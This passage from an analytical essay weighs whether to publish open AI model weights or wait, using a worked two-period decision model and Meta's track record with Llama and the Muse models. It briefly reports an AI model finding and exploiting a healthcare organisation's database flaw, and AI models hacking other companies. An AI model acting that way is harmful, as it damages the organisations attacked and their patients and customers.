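When the chance of harm, *p*, is 5 per cent, the limit is 21, so the harm has to be less than 21 times the benefit of one period's use. Here it is 30 times. A developer who asked only whether publishing was better than nothing would accept a ratio of up to 40, and would publish too early whenever it fell between 21 and 40. The limit is 101 if the chance of harm is 1 per cent, and 6 if it is 20 per cent.

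If the developer can withdraw a release, releasing is always better than waiting, by exactly *b*, because people use the model while the developer learns about it. Releasing early and fixing problems later is therefore a good policy for a closed service. It also mostly works for Linux, because users install the fixes.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something. Suppose its tests detect a harmful model only half the time, and it publishes whatever passes. The value of waiting then falls from 0.95 to about 0.23, which is worse than publishing now. With these numbers, the tests have to catch at least 69 per cent of harmful models for waiting to be the better choice. Outside researchers also learn much from published weights, so withholding a model can delay some of the evidence the developer is waiting for.

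In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei opposes a ban on open models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main demand is mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Tse and colleagues would go further for open models by setting stricter limits on their capabilities, because developers can't add protections after release.

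Developers can also offer a model as a service first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the service gives users 60 per cent of the benefit of the weights, this plan is worth 0.6 + 0.95 = 1.55, much more than either publishing now or waiting. But the service-only period has to be long enough to reveal problems, and Moonshot AI published its weights within weeks. Misuse of the service may also be a poor guide to misuse of the weights, because the service still has its safeguards.

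### Counting only the added harm

The *L* in this calculation should include only marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. Suppose criminals could do 25 of the 30 units of harm with a model that is already public. The new release then adds only 5, so publishing now is worth 1.75 and is better than waiting.

The American government adopted this standard in July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter about Linux. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, looked at the risks specific to open weights and set aside the general risks of AI. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concludes that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time",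 but should collect evidence, evaluate it, and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model.

That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2024. But the option it preserves applies only to unreleased models. If evidence had shown in 2025 that a 2024 model was dangerous, the government could have stopped the release of the next model but could not have recalled the one already released.

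The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also compares the benefits of openness with the additional risk of publishing a model's weights. In Tse and colleagues' summary, the benefits may outweigh that risk. The decision would therefore depend on the particular model.

If a developer excludes harm that criminals could have done without its model, then to be fair it must also exclude benefits that users could have had without it. If people can already download a similar model, the new one may also add only a tenth of the benefit. With *b* = 0.1 and *L* = 5, the harm is 50 times the benefit, and waiting is better again.

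Marginal risk also depends on what competitors do. If two companies have equally capable models ready, each can say that its release adds little risk because the other will publish anyway. Both may be right, but the harm would not happen if both waited. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, which means getting China to agree. He thinks that may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

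Anthropic itself made a marginal-risk argument when the American government restricted its models in June. According to The Next Web, the company called the order disproportionate and said the capability that prompted it was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that argument is valid, it also applies to open models that add as little risk.

### Would defenders have the advantage?

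Zuckerberg's main reply is that safety comes from a balance of power. In his August 2026 essay, published by Meta, he writes that people in a free society have always had tools they could use for harm, while the police and the army have had more weapons and better intelligence. With AI, he expects defenders to have more computing power, which lets them get more out of the same models, and sometimes better models too.

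He asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, he says, courts would be fairer than they are today. He makes the same argument about a superintelligent hacker. A person who had the only one could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure because their owners could use it to find and repair weak points.

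This is a good argument about organisations that can act on what the AI finds. However, both sides in a lawsuit know they are in it, and there is a judge. An attacker can try thousands of organisations and needs only one that is unprepared. A country's defenders may have far more computing power in total than its criminals, but that won't help a small clinic with an old system that nobody maintains.

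In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a further objection from David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC. An attacker's program gets a clear signal, because a break-in either works or fails, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's program works on live systems, where it is often unclear whether an action has worked. If it installs a bad patch or blocks the wrong traffic, it can shut down the business it is protecting. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which causes a delay that extra computing power doesn't remove.

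Chismon wrote this in September 2026, when officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September. Johnson quotes its officials as saying attackers could now work quickly and persistently at low cost by combining automated attack programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which someone chose the target and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it how. The model found and exploited a flaw in the organisation's database software within 90 minutes.

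This is evidence of harm from open models, but it doesn't show how much harm they added beyond what closed models would have allowed. The resellers offer unauthorised access to models through an API, so some of these attackers could presumably have used closed models, though they would have paid more and risked losing the account. The officials don't say how many attacks involved each kind of model. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) adds that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the attack programs are noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now. The NCSC thinks standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

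Open models can also help defenders. Zuckerberg writes that Hugging Face relied on widely available ones to patch vulnerabilities when it had a security incident in July 2026. The incident began with closed OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking ability, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the incident itself involved no open weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC also expect AI to help defenders, and AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists hardening systems, detecting intruders and automating the response as uses. CrowdStrike, whose analyst described the attack in Argentina, signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

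Zuckerberg's most useful suggestion is that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers to help secure critical systems. If this head start cut *L* from 30 to 15 in the example, publishing now would be worth 1.25, more than waiting. Early access could work well for software that someone maintains.

### The printing press and bioweapons

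LeCun thinks the danger is too small to justify restrictions. In the June 2026 speech transcribed by Belshaw, he compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". He said AI, like the press, gives many people access to human knowledge, and he considers restricting it very dangerous for democracy.

The printing press is a fair reminder that censorship does harm and that censors tend to exaggerate the danger. Encryption software is a closer precedent. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption for fear of helping criminals and hostile states, and Linux developers kept such code out of the main kernel partly because of rules like these. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and online banking now depends on encryption. But encryption mainly protects its user, and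 a press only prints what someone has already written, whereas the model in Argentina did the attacker's work.

LeCun also doubted the danger on technical grounds, saying that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where they can invent a little and a computer can check the result. That exception covers much of hacking, because attack programs are code and, as Chismon pointed out, an attacker finds out at once whether one works. LeCun's argument is therefore a weak reason to dismiss cyberattacks.

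Making a biological weapon requires work in the physical world, which is a reason to doubt that models will soon help someone do it. Zuckerberg adds that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He accepts that there is little history to judge from and says people should approach the question with humility.

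Amodei worries in particular that a capable model might let people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how slow a defence can be.

In the two-period model, waiting can be better than publishing even if the probability of disaster is small. Suppose an AI model is worth $1 billion per period to its users, and there is a one in a thousand chance that it enables a pandemic that would not otherwise have happened. Publishing is better than waiting only if that pandemic would cost less than about $1 trillion. Covid-19 cost the world economy several times as much. Someone who agrees with LeCun has to argue that the chance is far below one in a thousand, or that the same help is already available elsewhere.

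Zuckerberg says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could change or withdraw a model it offers only as a closed service, but after publishing a model's weights it could adjust only its future releases. He also wants governments to control the physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. Those measures would be more useful here than a change in Meta's release policy because they would reduce the harm from models already in circulation.

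### What if companies keep the strongest models to themselves?

Waiting can also do irreversible damage. Zuckerberg writes that "the most dangerous scenario" would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for their own use. He argues that, however responsible their reasons sounded, this could produce a single superintelligence that no other system could check. The July letter makes a more ordinary argument, that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

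The two-period model can include the risk that waiting leads to a concentration of power. If that risk is 2 per cent and the loss would also be 30, the value of waiting falls by 0.6, from 0.95 to 0.35. Publishing now, at 0.5, is then the better choice. Zuckerberg's argument can therefore justify an irreversible release if the release reduces the danger of such a concentration.

The effect of one release is hard to judge. If Meta publishes a model weaker than the one a competitor uses internally, the release might help outsiders check what the competitor does or make it harder for the competitor to dominate a market, but the competitor would still have the stronger model. Many small releases together could matter more than any single one.

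Meta could also use a closed service to give everyone the agent that Zuckerberg proposes, and it could switch that service off. Downloadable weights give users more independence because the developer has no control over their copies, which is also why it can't recall them.

Some critics reject the choice between concentrated and widely distributed superintelligence. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety. He noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development. A balance of power among people would not answer his objection, because he doubts that people would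 control the models at all.

### Meta's own exceptions

Zuckerberg has never promised to publish everything. He said on a 2024 podcast that open release might become unsafe if AI's capabilities changed significantly (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the framework's listed catastrophic scenarios, unless it could reduce the risk. It would not release a model that gave significant help towards such a scenario until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. The word "uniquely" made the policy partly a test of marginal risk.

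In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less, and pointed out that companies also have commercial reasons to keep models closed. Outsiders have trouble telling the two motives apart, because a company withholds the weights whether it is worried about safety or wants to sell access to the model.

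In the August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg writes that he shouldn't decide alone how Meta deploys superintelligence, so Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled. His shares carry enough votes to choose the directors, which limits their independence.

He doesn't set out the criteria in the essay, or say whether the directors can block a release in advance. Meta could still withdraw a closed model if they found a problem a month after its launch, but they would have to find a problem with an open model before Meta published the weights.

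## Has AI followed the course that Zuckerberg predicted in 2024?

Zuckerberg made three checkable forecasts in his July 2024 letter. He expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. He thought most developers would begin to use mainly open models, with Llama 3.1 as the turning point. He also expected Llama to become an industry standard, as Linux had. Llama has neither led the industry nor become its standard, and Meta has moved on to another family of models. But open models from other companies have spread quickly, so his forecast about developers has been more accurate than the two about Llama.

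### Was Llama ever the most advanced?

In the letter, Zuckerberg extrapolated from Llama's progress. Llama 2 had been a generation behind the best models in 2023, and Llama 3.1 was competitive with them in 2024, so he expected "future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry" (quoted in Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta's newest AI model to become the industry standard*). He was right about how close Meta had come. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed models when it came out. But to take the lead, Meta had to keep improving faster than its competitors.

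AI has not followed the course Zuckerberg predicted. In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and postponed a much larger one called Behemoth. It advertised Maverick's second place on LMArena, a site where people choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download came 32nd. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions for different tests.

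In June 2025 Zuckerberg put a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so his departure isn't clear evidence of a quarrel about openness.

The new division's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. *Muse Spark*, an assessment from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, dates the model to 8 April 2026. *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (Oman Observer, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that Meta turned to a closed model after falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

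Meta returned to open releases on 10 August 2026, sixteen months after Llama 4 came out, with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta distilled it from Muse Spark.

### Did Meta publish the weights it promised?

Reports of the August announcement differed on whether Meta would open Muse Spark itself. The article in the Oman Observer said it would "remain closed". Axios reported that Meta would open the weights of "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, and Nolan described the same plan. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company still intended to publish 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish 1.3.

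Meta released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, announcing them in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, explains that the open version had extra safety training because people would run it without the protections around Meta's own service. Meta therefore kept its promise about nine weeks later, though the published model differs slightly from the one it was selling. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimates that the extra training lowered the model's result by about one point on a widely used index of test scores.

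The licence is less generous than the word "open" suggests. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists its conditions:

- Products based on the model must display "Built with Muse".
- A company whose whole business takes in more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta. In a later lecture, Lambert describes this condition as applying to companies that sell access to the model.
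- Users must accept a policy on permitted uses.
- The conditions also cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it, so a developer can't be sure of being allowed to train another model on its answers.

An insurer can still use Muse Spark Open to process its own claims without paying Meta. The revenue limit matters more to companies that host the model for others. Llama 2's limit applied only to companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which meant a few giant competitors. The new limit is $20 million a month, so Meta can ask many ordinary cloud companies for a share of their income. That could weaken the competition among hosts that keeps an open model's price close to the cost of running it. Seven services offered Muse Spark Open on the first day, so customers have a choice for now. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst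 violations, but nobody has tested the terms in court.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary. Lambert placed Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the usual tests, and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Meta has therefore come close to the position that Zuckerberg forecast for Llama, but more than a year late and with a model that outsiders can't download.

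### How far behind are open models?

Raschka measures the lag by counting back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The scores come from an index that puts old and new models on one scale.

| Open model | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
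| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's claim to have the most capable American open model had lasted less than seven weeks.

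Open models have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier, which is impressive given how much less their developers spend. But when the best open model at the end of 2026 was released, it was about as far behind the frontier as Llama 3.1 was in 2024. In Zuckerberg's account, Linux was cheap and adaptable first and became more advanced later. Open models are already cheap and adaptable, but there is little sign yet that they are becoming more advanced than closed ones. The gap may also be somewhat larger than it appears, because companies may have stronger closed models that they haven't released.

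The lag depends on the task as well. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for Epoch AI from October 2026, finds that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 reached first place in a ranking of models that write website code. On professional work that experts graded, however, it was 92 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The expected result of a comparison follows from the difference in points:

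share of comparisons the stronger model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

So the experts would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 times in 100. That difference might matter to a law firm but not to a company that wants a cheap first draft.

### Do most developers mainly use open models?

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers in 2026. Among those who used open or closed models, 79 per cent used open ones and 71 per cent used closed ones, including half who used both.

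The survey can't settle Zuckerberg's forecast about what developers "primarily" use, because it doesn't show how the half who used both open and closed models divided their work. Open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Poor performance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. It was named as a problem by 17 per cent of respondents, compared with 27 per cent who named the cost of computing and infrastructure and 24 per cent who named maintenance and updates. Suppliers of closed models handle much of the infrastructure and maintenance themselves.

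The best evidence for the forecast comes from OpenRouter. In mid-2025 open models handled about a fifth of its tokens. By August 2026 eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, in the number of requests. But OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and its customers can try new models more easily than most. Large companies still usually chose OpenAI or Anthropic in the spring of 2026. The forecast has come true on OpenRouter, about two years after Llama 3.1, but nobody has shown that it holds for developers in general.

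Chinese models have also become increasingly popular in the United States as companies try to cut their AI bills, according to the New York Times article in the Oman Observer. The article gives no figures on how common this is.

The Chinese models became a political issue in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns about them with regulators, and Nvidia and others argued against restrictions. According to Mozilla, by September the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

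### Why usage and revenue differ

Open models look much stronger by usage than by revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That was about twice the daily volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The paper also puts the annualized revenue of Anthropic, which sells closed models, at more than $65 billion.

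A rough calculation shows how both can be true. In 2025 Nagle and Yue found that open models on OpenRouter cost $0.23 per million tokens on average. At that price, Fireworks would earn:

40 million × $0.23 = $9.2 million a day, or about $3.4 billion a year

That is roughly a twentieth of Anthropic's revenue. The real figure could be quite different, because prices have changed since 2025 and large customers negotiate their own, but no plausible price would raise it to the level of Anthropic's revenue.

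Linux also passed Unix in shipments more than a decade before it did in sales, so a small share of revenue today doesn't prove that open models will lose. But the Linux sales figures included the machines, whereas nobody records a sale of AI when a customer runs an open model on its own computers. When a customer rents an open model, competition among hosts keeps the price low. Open models could therefore do most of the world's AI work and still bring in a small part of the revenue. Meta might have been content with that in 2024, because it wanted cheap AI to support its advertising, but developers that depend on selling access would not be.

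### Many families instead of one Llama

Zuckerberg had some evidence when he called Llama the Linux of AI. In *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, Goldman (2024) reported in November that people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. She cited Lambert, then at the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that more than 90 per cent of the open models in use were based on Llama.

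That position didn't last. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture from October, includes a timeline of important open-weight models. Meta made four of the eight models listed for 2023 and 2024, but none of the ten listed from January 2025 to August 2026. Five Chinese companies made nine of those ten, and OpenAI made the other. The list is one researcher's choice and omits Llama 4 and the Muse models, but it agrees with the usage figures from OpenRouter.

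Open AI has no equivalent of the Linux kernel, because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, Meta and Amazon each train their own models. Developers learn from one another's published methods, but an improvement to Alibaba's Qwen does not directly help users of Z.ai's GLM. In this respect the market is more like Unix in the late 1980s, when several manufacturers maintained their own versions, than like Linux in 2005. Customers are better off than Unix customers were, because they can usually switch models without rewriting their software.

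The software used to run the models has developed more like the Linux kernel than the models themselves have. Muse Spark Open runs on vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that answer requests on large machines, and on llama.cpp, which a programmer wrote in 2023 to run the first Llama on an ordinary computer. People improve all three programs in small pieces, as they do with Linux. Zuckerberg expected developers to build tools around Llama that would make it cheaper to run. They did, but the tools don't depend on Llama and now run models from many companies.

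### When the sponsor stops

A bank that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in 2024 to sort customers' complaints would have lost nothing when Meta turned to closed models, because it would still have the weights. Meta's developer site also still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models. Muse Spark Open gives its users the same protection. It has 816 billion weights, and Meta says the whole model can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with a terabyte of memory between them. Someone who owns those machines can keep using it even if Meta never releases another model.

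The bank had no right to a better Llama, because publishing one model doesn't oblige a company to train or publish the next. If it wanted a better model in early 2026, it could wait for Meta without knowing whether another Llama would come, or it could fine-tune a different company's model and repeat its tests. The bank and thousands of other users could have fine-tuned Llama further, but they had neither the money nor the organisation to train its successor, whereas Linux development could have continued without IBM.

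Zuckerberg's forecast that Llama would become the standard was wrong, which was fortunate for the bank and other users of open models. If every open developer had still depended on Llama in 2025, Meta's sixteen-month break could have held all of them back. Instead, the bank could adopt good models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others.

The remaining sponsors are no more obliged to keep releasing open models than Meta was. In mid-October Lambert wrote that the industry was asking where the next models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai were, since neither had released a major one since the summer. The French company Mistral had announced a strong model without publishing its weights. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks later, but until then its users could only wait. Most of the leading sponsors are also Chinese, so a single decision in Beijing to restrict releases, or in Washington to restrict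 their use, could affect several families of models at once. Customers who spread their work across Qwen, Kimi and GLM are protected if one company changes its plans, but not if a government restricts all three.

### Does Meta favour openness only when it is behind?

In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick accuses Zuckerberg of starting to warn about concentrated power at about the time Meta lost it. Masnick thinks Zuckerberg is arguing for openness because Meta is losing the AI race, and recalls that Facebook used to sue companies that tried to build on top of it, including a startup that let people reach their own Facebook accounts through its site. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* makes a similar complaint, and adds that Meta's custom licences undermine the spirit of open-source software.

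The dates only partly fit the charge that Meta releases models openly when it is behind. Meta was behind when it published Llama 2 and when it returned to open releases in August 2026. But it was also behind in 2025, when it began developing a closed model. A better explanation may be that Meta publishes a model when it expects to gain more from wide use than from selling access. That would also explain why, in October 2026, it gave away an older model and kept Muse Wonder, the one it could most easily sell.

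Masnick accepts nearly everything Zuckerberg says about open models but distrusts Zuckerberg himself. These views are consistent, because whether a hospital is safer with its own copy of a model depends on the hospital and the model, not on who makes the argument. Zuckerberg's interests matter more when he makes a promise, such as his statement that Meta would resume open releases. Meta has kept that promise so far, but it had good commercial reasons to, and those could change before the next model is ready.
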